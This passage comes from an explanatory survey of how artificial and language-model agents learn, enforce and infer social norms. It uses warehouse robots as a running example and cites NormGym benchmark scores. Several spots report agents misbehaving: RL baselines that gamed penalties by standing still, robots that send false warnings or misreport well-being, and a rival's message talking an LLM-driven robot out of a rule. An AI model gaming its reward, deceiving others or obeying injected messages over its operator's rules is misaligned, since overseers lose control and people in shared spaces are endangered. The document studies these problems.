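- They normally stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps in this game. When they let it continue, earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. One possible reason is that once free-riding had nearly disappeared, the record contained no more examples of it, so the classifier forgot that the group disapproved and free-riding returned. Another is that agents still exploring at random punished some that were cleaning, and the classifier copied the mistake.
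- When each agent learned only from punishments it observed itself, the group did better than without a classifier but worse than with the full record. Each agent had fewer examples, so its picture of the norm was probably less accurate.
- When they set both α and β to 0.9, earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of agents without a classifier. The usual values in this game were 1 and 2. A penalty of 0.9 is less than the 1 point an apple is worth, so it could pay an agent to punish a blameless rival and take its apple.

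The need to stop training is a serious limitation, because a classifier that no longer learns cannot pick up a new norm. If the operator moved the loading bay, robots with a frozen classifier would still get a bonus for punishing others that entered the old bay. Designers would have to restart training and accept that the robots might forget the old norms.

The classifier also receives only one image at a time. It can recognise a grey agent, but one image would not show whether a robot in the narrow aisle has kept a priority robot waiting for 2 steps or 22. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips instead. Even with clips, a classifier in a real warehouse would have no colour change to show that a robot had ignored a piece of packaging.

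In principle, agents can learn this way while they work, without a simulator. But the classifier in the berry game trained for 100 million steps, which would take more than three years at one step per second. With a 2024 method, agents that infer explicit rules from others' behaviour have needed orders of magnitude less experience.

In a 2026 market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, fines and warnings from a central program reduced collusion between language-model sellers much more than a written ban did. This supports the idea that sanctions change behaviour, but it leaves the second-order problem open because no seller had to pay to punish another.

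### Arbitrary rules as a source of information

The classifier may forget a norm because violations become rare. Agents that have never seen the norm have similar difficulty learning it in a well-behaved group, where nobody breaks the rules and so nobody is punished. One possible remedy is to add more rules, even arbitrary ones. An arbitrary rule, which several papers call a "silly rule", is enforced even though its content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

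*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although neither practice seems to make the arrows work better. Ethnographers described one man who used brightly coloured feathers and made his arrows much longer than usual. The others mocked him, which suggests these practices are rules and not just habits.

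Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom always punish violations while others never do. In each interaction, a rule applies and two agents meet, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if the outsider breaks it, but arbitrary rules don't affect the victim's score.

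If a share θ of the group are punishers, a victim can expect 2θ − 1 points from an important rule, so the group is worth belonging to only if θ is above one half. The agents do not know θ. They start with a belief equivalent to having already seen a certain number of punishers, A, and non-punishers, B, and estimate θ as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

After each interaction, the agents add 1 to the corresponding count. They can leave the group at any time for a payoff of 0, after which they never return.

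In the main experiment, θ was 0.6, so staying was the right choice. Agents that started with A = 30 and B = 20 were fairly sure of this. The researchers simulated a loss of confidence in other groups by giving agents starting values of A = 1.2 and B = 0.8, which also give an estimate of 0.6. After meeting one non-punisher, a confident agent lowers its estimate only to 0.59, but an unsure agent lowers it to 0.4 and has reason to consider leaving.

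Arbitrary rules add interactions without replacing any of the important ones. If 90% of interactions fall under arbitrary rules, an agent observes ten bystanders for every important interaction. It can then learn that most members punish violations, and it loses nothing when a bystander fails to punish a violation of an arbitrary rule. About 75% of the groups with this many arbitrary rules survived for the equivalent of 250 important interactions per agent, with 50 members on average. The surviving groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members.

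The same information helped agents leave groups that had stopped being useful. When the researchers lowered θ to 0.4, members lost 0.2 points on average each time they were victims under an important rule. Groups with many arbitrary rules broke up quickly, while those with few lasted longer and their members lost more.

These benefits depend on punishers losing few points. They lose some in every interaction by signaling that they will punish. When 90% of the rules are arbitrary, they signal ten times per important interaction. At θ = 0.6, an agent gains an average of 0.1 points per important interaction, since it is the victim half the time. If each signal uses 0.02 points, a punisher loses 0.2 points per important interaction, twice what it gains. When the agents already knew that most members punished, arbitrary rules only added to these losses, and groups with many such rules were more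 likely to collapse.

Each agent in this model is permanently a punisher or a non-punisher, so no punisher can decide to leave punishing to others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite earlier research in which signalling kept non-punishers from free-riding on punishers, but their own simulations do not test this.

They also warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. Important rules probably differ between groups only for a reason, while arbitrary rules can differ without one. A robot that moves to a new warehouse should expect the rule against endangering people to apply there too, but the rule about which colour of light to flash may be different. If the robot can't obey both, it should break the rule about lights. *NormGym* also includes arbitrary rules among those that newcomers have to infer.

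### The poisonous-berry experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their agents fixed behaviour. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) had agents learn both to punish and to comply in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. The agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had difficulty working out which of their many earlier actions had caused the harm.

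A robot would have the same difficulty if crossing a chemical spill saved it 2 steps but ruined its wheels 50 steps later, a loss of 20 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the damage would count for only about 0.1 points when the robot decides whether to cross, and the robot would have done many other things before its wheels failed. A 5-point punishment on the next step would count for 4.5 points and follow directly from the crossing.

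The experiment compared three conditions:

- There was no taboo, and agents had to discover the poison for themselves.
- There was a taboo on eating the poisonous berry.
- There was a taboo on the poisonous berry and another on a harmless one.

When an agent broke a taboo, the environment marked the agent so that others could see it had done something wrong. Punishment took points from a marked agent and gave some to the punisher. Agents therefore had reason to avoid being marked and to look for others who were.

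Agents were better at avoiding the poisonous berry when it was taboo than when they had to discover the danger themselves. Adding the pointless taboo improved the group's returns further, even though it made agents avoid a berry that was good to eat. In an earlier version of the experiment from 2020, this advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning.

The second taboo helped because it gave the agents more practice at punishing. Suppose that, of every 100 robots one robot meets, only 1 has crossed the spill. The robot rarely has a chance to learn what a marked robot looks like and that punishing one is rewarded. If an arbitrary rule about flashing a light before turning adds 10 violators per 100 encounters, the robot gets 11 chances instead of 1. What it learns also applies to robots that cross the spill, so crossing becomes riskier and fewer robots do it. Robots punished for not flashing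 also get practice at avoiding punishment.

In the 2018 simulations, agents already knew how to punish and used arbitrary rules to find out how many others would. In the 2022 results, such rules instead helped agents learn how to punish. In both cases, arbitrary rules help most while agents are still learning or unsure, and are a burden afterwards. An operator might therefore use one to train new robots in a simulator and leave it out of the rules for the real floor.

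The experiment cannot show how a group arrives at a norm, because the environment supplied the taboos and marked the violators. It also avoided the second-order problem by rewarding agents that punished correctly. The Classifier Norm Model replaced the supplied rule with one that agents learn from each other. It kept the reward for punishing, but as a bonus generated within the agent.

### Warnings and hints

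Punishment is burdensome partly because it interrupts somebody's work. A disapproving signal is much less of a burden, so agents may be more willing to send one. In *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study, people and simulated agents played a game in which they could keep their money or contribute to a common fund. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) reports that punishment combined with messages about the norm led to higher and more stable cooperation.

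Emotions can also serve as signals. *Noe* (2021) simulated agents in a queue and found that a group whose agents had emotions and considered the consequences of their actions enforced the queueing norm faster than a group that used sanctions alone. In the sanctions-only group, agents that had not yet learned to queue took advantage of those that had, and many agents died while waiting. Complying early can therefore harm an agent even when the whole group eventually follows the norm.

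Tzeng and colleagues compared several signals in a simulated pandemic. Each group had 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, who moved between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. A norm prohibited infected agents from entering public places. Other agents could respond to violations in the following ways:

- A sanction forced the violator into quarantine and cost it 1 point.
- A "tell" was an explicit message that the behaviour would lead to a sanction. The receiver treated it as a possible sanction with 50% of the weight of a real one.
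- A hint was a show of coldness from which the receiver had to infer disapproval. It counted as a possible sanction with 30% of the weight.

The agents learned by Q-learning, with the messages and hints added to their rewards as advance information about what might follow. One group received no signals. The researchers gave each of the others the same overall rate of signals, 38%. One of them received only sanctions, and the rest received sanctions at a rate of 20% and a milder signal at 18%. These are the averages over 20 runs, once the groups had stabilised:

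| Signals | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% |
| Sanctions only | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% |
| Sanctions and messages | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% |
| Sanctions and hints | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% |

The group with hints did best on every measure and was the fastest to adopt the norm of staying at home when infected. Its agents also achieved more of their own goals, with a score of 0.31 compared with 0.26 under sanctions alone.

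These figures are weaker evidence for mild signals than they seem. Explicit messages gave no advantage over sanctions alone, unlike in *Punish and Voice*, and expressed emotions made most results worse. The group with hints received both the 30% advance warning and the emotional reactions, which carried half the weight of a sanction, so its signals were stronger in total than those of the group with messages.

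Compliance with the norm hardly differed between the groups with sanctions, at 95% to 99%. Vaccination, which no norm required, differed much more. The prohibition on public places included the clinic, and observers mistook healthy agents for ill ones 20% of the time, so agents may have learned to stay away from the clinic to avoid quarantine. That would explain why the group without signals vaccinated more than twice as many agents as the group with sanctions alone. It is less clear why hints reversed this effect.

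Tzeng and colleagues also assumed that agents send honest signals and understand each other's signals. In a warehouse with competing owners, a robot could send false warnings to keep rivals away from a good route. A hint also works only if the receiver has a reason to care about it. In the simulation, just over half of the signals were still sanctions, so hints warned of a real risk of being sanctioned. The simulation did not test whether hints would work without that risk.

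### Learners that protect the worst-off

An agent that learns norms from sanctions learns what its group punishes, whether or not the norm is good. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, object that this derives what ought to be from what is. Their agent, RAWL·E, therefore judges its own actions by the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off member of the group as well off as possible.

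After each action, the agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after it, and rewards or punishes itself:

$$F = \begin{cases} +\xi & \text{if the minimum has risen} \\ 0 & \text{if it has not changed} \\ -\xi & \text{if it has fallen} \end{cases}$$

The agent adds F to its ordinary reward and learns from the total. In the experiments, ξ was 0.4, and the agent also received the penalty if it could have raised the minimum but did not. No other agent has to punish it, so the group has no second-order free-rider problem.

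A separate module records the agent's habits as if-then rules and scores each one by how often the agent uses it and how much reward it brings. A rule becomes a norm when 90% of the agents share it. People can read these norms, unlike those in a neural classifier.

Woodgate and colleagues tested groups of four agents that could collect berries, eat them or throw them to each other. In one scenario, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. The researchers compared RAWL·E agents, which used a fairness principle, with agents that used the same learning algorithm without it. Both kinds of agent earned 0.5 points for throwing a berry to another agent, but the researchers lowered the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8 so that these agents would not simply have more to gain. The results are averages over 2,000 test episodes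 of up to 50 steps.

| Measure | Without the principle | With the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of episode in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Well-being combines an agent's health with the berries it carries. Inequality halved and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by about 50%, without a loss to the group. The RAWL·E agents more often followed norms such as throwing a berry when they were healthy, had some berries and saw that a neighbour was doing badly. The difference in berries eaten by the agent that ate the fewest was not statistically significant, and the episodes were barely longer. With four agents, a norm reaches 90% adoption only if all of them follow it, so the experiment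 provides little evidence about larger groups with dissenters.

The principle might not settle who goes first at a junction, where the robot that goes first gets 4 points and the one that yields gets 1. Suppose robot A has 40 points and robot B has 10. If A yields, B rises to 14, and if A goes first, B rises to 11. The lower score goes up either way, so A earns the same bonus and prefers to go first. A bonus that grew with the size of the improvement would give A a reason to yield, but it would have to outweigh the 3 points A loses by yielding.

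Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that putting fairness and reward on a single scale lets agents trade one for the other, and suggest combining their method with explicit rules against unethical outcomes. They also want to test other ethical principles, which may conflict with maximin.

Competing owners may object to the method. A RAWL·E agent has to observe the well-being of every other agent, so each owner would have to disclose how well its robots are doing. An owner could then gain by under-reporting its robots' well-being, because the other robots would give way to whichever robot seemed worst off.

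## Inferring unwritten norms by observation

Agents that learn norms from sanctions need long training and many violations, and a robot joining a well-run warehouse has neither. If nobody has written the rules down, it has to infer them mostly from what the others do and avoid doing.

Avoidance is harder to interpret than punishment. If the newcomer sees a robot go around the loading bay, that is evidence of a ban only if the robot would have gained by cutting through, so the newcomer has to consider what the other robots are trying to achieve.

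### Mining norms from event logs

In norm mining, a program searches a record of events for patterns that might be norms. It can do this by collecting the events just before each sanction and looking for what they have in common.

A program might have a log of 1,000 robot trips, 40 of which ended in a fine. In the five steps before the fine, 38 of the 40 robots had turned left and 36 had entered the loading bay. Counting only these trips would favor a ban on turning left, so the program should also check the trips without fines. Robots turned left on 900 of all the trips, and about 4% of these ended in a fine, the same share as for all trips. They entered the bay on only 50 trips, and 72% of these ended in a fine. The program should therefore propose a ban on entering the bay.

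Duties are harder to infer because the log has no entry for something a robot failed to do. To find the aisle duty, the program has to compare fined robots with others in the same situation and detect that the fined ones did not leave. It can identify the 20-step deadline only if the log includes some robots that left just in time and some that left just too late.

If the log contains no sanctions, the program can find regularities but cannot tell norms from habits. For example, every robot may recharge when its battery falls below 20% only because it would otherwise stop working. In their review, Alcaraz and colleagues recommend combining methods for identifying norms with language models and testing them in more complex environments.

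### Inferring constraints from routes

Another approach, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, infers hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who obey them, as *NormGym* summarises it. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning starts from a constraint and looks for the best policy. The inverse method must be given the experts' goal, and it looks for constraints that would explain why they passed up a better route to it.

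A maximum-likelihood version, which Scobee and Sastry proposed in 2019, chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. In a simple form, the probability of a permitted route τ is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)/T}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')/T}}$$

Here R is the total reward for a route, and the sum covers all permitted routes. The "temperature" T sets how often robots choose a worse route. The route through the bay has a reward of −4, and the route around it −10. When T is 15, a robot free to use either goes through the bay with probability 0.6 and around it with probability 0.4.

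If the bay is open, the probability that four robots all go around it is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. If the bay is forbidden, the detour is the only route, so the probability is 1. A ban therefore makes the robots' behaviour about 39 times as likely. Forbidding a corner that neither route passes through would not change the probability, so there is no reason for the program to add that constraint.

This version suits carefully selected experts better than ordinary traffic. Under a strict ban, a crossing has probability zero, so the program would reject the ban after a single robot crossed, even if a hundred others had gone around.

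### Bayesian rule induction

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) give an agent a degree of belief in each possible rule, so a violation lowers its belief in that rule without reducing it to zero.

The agent starts with a list of candidate rules, which a program generates by combining features of the environment with different thresholds. In the experiments, the program produced 68 candidates (31 prohibitions and 37 duties), many of which differed only in the threshold. For example, separate candidates required a cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30%, 35% or 40% dirty. The agent cannot learn a rule outside the list. If the list has no term for "booked", a robot cannot learn that it must stay off a charging point that another robot has booked.

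The agent assumes that all the others know and follow the same norms, so it can combine its observations of all the agents without working out what each one believes about the rules. This assumption can mislead a robot that moves between a hall where robots keep left and one where they keep right. It would see evidence for and against each rule and might accept neither.

To judge how likely an action is under a candidate rule, the agent plans from the other robot's point of view. It estimates how good each action would be if the rule were in force, counting a violation as a loss, and converts these values into probabilities with a formula like the one for routes. With T at 15 and a loss of 50 points for breaking the ban, a robot with a parcel for the far side crosses the bay with probability 0.05, compared with 0.6 without the ban.

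After seeing an action a, the agent updates its belief in the rule ν by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\nu \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)}{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu) + P(a \mid \text{no } \nu)\,(1 - P(\nu))}$$

It does this separately for each candidate. Considering every combination would be impossible, since 68 rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets.

Finally, the agent plans its own actions, normally by pursuing its own reward while avoiding violations of the prohibitions it has accepted. When something triggers a duty, the agent switches to a second mode and looks for the quickest way to fulfil that duty. It doesn't plan for duties that might arise later, so a robot could enter the aisle just before a priority robot reaches the entrance. It also handles duties in the order they arise, so it might miss a 5-step deadline while dealing with an older duty that could have waited.

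### Working out the ban on the loading bay

Suppose a newcomer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the bay is off limits. It watches five robots carrying parcels to the far side. Four go around the bay, and the fifth crosses it and receives a sanction from the operator. The operator sanctions a robot that crosses with probability 0.9 if there is a ban and 0.02 if there isn't, since the robot could be fined for something else.

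| What the newcomer sees | Probability with a ban | Probability without a ban | Belief in the ban afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 5% |
| First robot goes around | 0.95 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Second robot goes around | 0.95 | 0.4 | 23% |
| Third robot goes around | 0.95 | 0.4 | 41% |
| Fourth robot goes around | 0.95 | 0.4 | 63% |
| Fifth robot crosses | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12% |
| The operator sanctions the fifth robot | 0.9 | 0.02 | 86% |

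The crossing offsets the evidence from almost three avoidances, because robots rarely cross if there is a ban. The sanction more than reverses the crossing's effect. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments did not include sanctions, so the last row extends their method, but they point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply.

If the newcomer had seen the crossing go unpunished, its belief would have fallen from 12% to about 1%. Such a large drop is reasonable only if the operator catches nearly every violation. If the operator catches 30% of violations, a sanction raises the belief to 68% instead of 86%, and an unpunished crossing lowers it only to 9%. A newcomer therefore needs some idea of how well the operator monitors the floor.

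The newcomer also needs to know where the other robots are going. If competing owners keep their robots' destinations secret, it could mistake four deliveries on the near side for four cases of avoidance. If the four robots belong to one owner and run the same program, they are closer to one observation than to four, so the newcomer's belief should be nearer to 11% than to 63%.

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's main learning experiment, the agent followed a rule only once its belief in the rule reached 95%, so a newcomer at 86% would still cross the bay. It could instead weigh the expected loss. At 86%, crossing has an expected loss of 43 points and saves only 6, so the newcomer should go around. It should start avoiding the bay once its belief exceeds 12%, which happens after the second avoidance. Weighing the expected loss is a much better policy for a rule that protects people, even if the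 newcomer sometimes takes a detour around a bay that is open to everyone.

### Norms learned, imagined and forgotten

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents ate apples, which grew more slowly as the river became dirtier. One learner watched for 300 steps as three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's land, a cleaner's duty to clean the river and a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner.

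The researchers measured recall, the share of the real norms that the learner accepted, and precision, the share of its accepted norms that were real. These are averages over 13 runs with all five norms active:

| Steps observed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had typically accepted about four of the five real norms and about nine that did not exist. More observation helped it find the real ones but also led it to accept more false ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision was 0.06.

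Agents that learn norms by ordinary reinforcement learning need far more than 300 steps. But the Bayesian learner had an advantage in this comparison, because it started with a list of candidate rules and a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and it could see everything the other agents did.

The learner accepted false norms partly because some situations never arose. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A warehouse robot could make the same mistake if it did not know that pallets were blocking the bay.

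Some of the candidates also overlapped. Suppose the floor of the loading bay is yellow and the list includes both "do not enter the bay" and "do not drive on yellow". If the robot updates the two rules separately, its belief in each rises to 63% after four avoidances and eventually approaches 100%. If it considers them together, each reaches only about 40% after four avoidances, because either rule is enough to explain the avoidance. With more avoidances, both level off at about 51%. The robot is then almost certain that it must stay out of the bay, but unsure why. It therefore needs to apply its threshold to the action rather than to each rule.

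The learner made the opposite error about the farmer's duty to pay. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to deliver the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist. After 300 steps, its belief in the duty averaged only 40%. In the warehouse, a newcomer that sees a robot trapped in the aisle might likewise infer that robots don't have to make way.

#### Passing norms to new agents

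Another experiment tested whether norms survive as agents die and are replaced. There were six agents with limited lifespans, two in each of three roles, and three of these original agents knew the norms. When an agent died, a novice with little belief in any norm replaced it. Prohibitions on taking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but all duties disappeared, even when agents lived for 600.

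One reason is that novices had fewer chances to observe duties. A novice could learn a general prohibition from all five other agents, but a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner.

The way agents handled uncertainty probably made this worse. Every 10 steps, each agent chose at random which norms to follow, with probabilities equal to its beliefs. If an agent has a 60% belief in a duty that takes 20 steps to fulfil, it has to select the duty twice in a row, which has a probability of 36%. Otherwise it abandons the task, and the novice watching it sees less evidence of the duty. The novice then believes in the duty less and fulfils it less often. Letting agents finish any duty they have started might break this cycle.

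The researchers also put three learners together without any experienced agents. The learners gradually agreed on some norms, but many were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Each agent lost points for breaking any norm it believed in, so it complied, and the others took its compliance as evidence for the norm. Assuming that others know the rules helps a single newcomer, but it can lead a group of newcomers to adopt rules that nobody wanted.

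### Testing language models in NormGym

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent had to choose from a fixed list of rules, whereas a language model can consider any rule it can put into words, including one its designers did not foresee. *NormGym* tests whether this flexibility helps a newcomer learn a hidden norm.

The newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café or pharmacy, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It gets 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't succeed just by recalling ordinary good manners. They fall into four families:

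| Family | Norms | Example | Closest warehouse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door | Staying out of the loading bay |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents must move clockwise around the outer ring | Keeping right |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue bends one step left, then runs straight | Queueing for the aisle |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents with orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right | Using the charging point only in a reserved slot |

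An agent can avoid violations by standing still, so none of these norms works like the duty to leave the aisle.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. At least one of the other agents does not know the norm, so the newcomer has violations to observe. At every step, the model chooses an action and updates a written hypothesis about the norm.

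The researchers then freeze that statement and test the model in three new episodes in the café and three in a place it has not seen. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which means an agent cannot comply by coincidence. Joint success requires reaching both goals without a single violation. These are the percentages for the café:

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | Goals reached |
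|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 90.3 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, better version | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human runs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

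Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing it. What the models did learn carried over well to new places, where Opus 5 scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7%.

Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, and the researchers kept only the best result for each norm. The human score therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, but it is higher than the average person would have scored.

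#### Learning to stand still

The researchers trained the deep reinforcement learning baselines with an algorithm called DQN, using two kinds of neural network. They trained a separate network for each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had.

Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached 100% and 98.3% of their goals in the café, but their joint success was only 6.7% and 8.7%. With the penalties, joint success rose slightly to 8.0% and 12.7%, while the share of goals reached fell to 10.7% and 16.0%. The networks had learned to avoid penalties by standing still. They waited on about 55% of steps and did nothing else in about one in five test episodes.

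Giving the networks extra points for moving towards the goal helped them reach it more often, but did not consistently increase how often they reached it while following the norms. This joint success rate rose from 8.0% to 8.7% for one kind of network and fell from 12.7% to 7.3% for the other. The norms they learned were also specific to the café, and in new places both kinds had a joint success rate of only 2.0%.

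#### Ignoring what others are allowed to do

The language models' statements of the norm improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then changed little, even though the models kept breaking the norm and seeing sanctions. The statements improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, or relying equally on watching others and on their own experience.

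In one run of *NormGym*, where every violation brings a sanction, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone in a different group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. Any one of them was enough to disprove the rule, but the model revised its conclusion only after one of its own moves was sanctioned.

The set-up may explain part of this neglect. The prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appeared as crosses in an image. The model's memory also held only the last ten steps and up to five older ones that involved sanctions, so it never contained all 173 moves. A fairer test of learning from others would give both kinds of sanction the same prominence and keep a longer record.

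The models also inferred rules that didn't exist, much as the Bayesian learner did. About 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final statements had no basis in the real norm. In one case, Opus 5 correctly worked out how the queue bent but added a required exit route and areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, so the percentage depends partly on that model's judgement.

#### Training on one set of norms, testing on another

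The researchers also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to infer norms. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. The training tasks included choosing a permitted action and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm.

The model improved on the tasks it was trained on. Training on judgement alone, for example, raised its accuracy at judging moves from 53.4% to 79.9%. The gains on the full test were much smaller. Joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% after combined training on actions and judgements, and to no more than 3.9% after any other kind of training. The test had only three café episodes for each of the 17 norms, so 13.7% is 7 successes out of 51, and the ranking of the training methods is uncertain. The trained models still barely changed their beliefs after observing others.

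This doesn't show that training cannot work, since a larger model might learn more from it. The researchers acknowledge this limit and that real communities are more complicated than theirs. In *NormGym*, each community has one fixed norm, sanctions are public and immediate, and the other agents follow scripts. A newcomer to a warehouse would have to learn several norms at once, some of which might change, from sanctions it might never see.

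### Telling norms from habits

*NormGym* uses Gillian Hadfield and colleagues' account of normative competence, in which a competent agent detects sanctions, works out which behaviour caused them, and adjusts both its own compliance and how it sanctions others. The newcomers in *NormGym* cannot sanction anyone, so the benchmark leaves out the ability to adjust how one sanctions others.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, stress that a competent agent must be able to learn a community's norms from interaction alone, without relying on norms it picked up in training. They argue that training a model on a fixed set of values or preferences cannot give it this ability, because norms differ between groups and change quickly.

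One test used a group of language models that discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two established members followed a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". They shared their answers with a newcomer only if its last message followed the norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." This sanction is harder to learn from than a red cross because it does not show which part of the message was wrong. Learning the norm would help the newcomer, since the others' answers improved its own.

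Newcomers with only a memory of the last ten discussions largely failed to learn the norms, even when they used a frontier model. The researchers then added a "normative module", which edits the newcomer's draft message to fit the community's norm. The simplest version makes the draft resemble earlier conversations. Other versions first infer the norm and write it down, some by comparing accepted messages with rejected ones or by modelling what each member expects.

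The simplest version worked best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. Across all versions, modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact number of words or other items only about 17% of the time. Language models often miscount, so in some of these failures the module may have inferred the norm correctly but failed to carry it out.

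#### Copying everything

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer could have distinguished these habits from the norm, because members without a given habit still took part in the discussion. But modules that followed the norm more often also copied the habits more often, and many copied the habits more than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module inferred that every message also needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish". Modules that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less.

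Young children also copy unnecessary actions, but earlier studies found that they do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether the models do the same, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers did not become more selective. Their accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell sharply with nearly all the modules. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model for the modules.

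*NormGym* reports more favourable results. It added an unrelated habit to all the other agents' behaviour and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had previously followed perfectly. The model still succeeded every time on six of them. On one of the other two, it took the other agents' regular pauses as evidence of a queueing rule and missed the real rule about a door.

The two results are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than those in Wynn and colleagues' modules, the red crosses marked exactly which moves broke the norm, and the test covered only norms the model had already mastered. Models may therefore separate norms from habits fairly well when sanctions are clear but poorly when silence is the only sanction.

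Wynn and colleagues suggest that agents need to work out causes, by asking whether the group would still have rejected a message if it had lacked a particular behaviour. A robot can sometimes find out by experiment. If it has copied another fleet's habit of flashing a light before turning, it can skip the flash a few times and see whether anyone objects. It can't safely test the loading bay ban, because it would have to drive in among people. The operator should state that rule outright, which is also what helped GPT-5.6 Sol most.

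## Language-model agents living under shared rules

An owner can also put a language model in charge of a robot and give it the operator's rules in plain English. The rules then don't have to be turned into formulas, and the robots can agree on new rules by talking to each other. But a model may still break a rule it has been given, because the rule is only part of its input text.

### How a rule in words becomes an action

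A language-model agent works in a loop. At each step, a program builds a prompt from the agent's instructions, goal and observations, some of its memories, and recent messages from other agents. The model responds with an action, which the program carries out. The model itself retains nothing between steps, so it has to interpret the shared rules again each time.

Suppose a model controls robot R, which is collecting items in the aisle when priority robot P arrives. R could overstay for several reasons:

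- The robots agreed on the aisle rule last week, and the program does not retrieve that memory.
- The model loses count of the 20 steps, because no automaton counts them for it.
- The model gives more weight to its instruction to finish the job.
- Another robot sends the message "P has gone the other way, so carry on", and the model believes it.

When R's rule is in its prompt, the rule and another robot's message are both text, so a rival can try to talk R out of complying. A shield would ignore the message. Other robots can also persuade R to comply, which lets norms spread through conversation.

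### Agreeing on a limit for a shared lake

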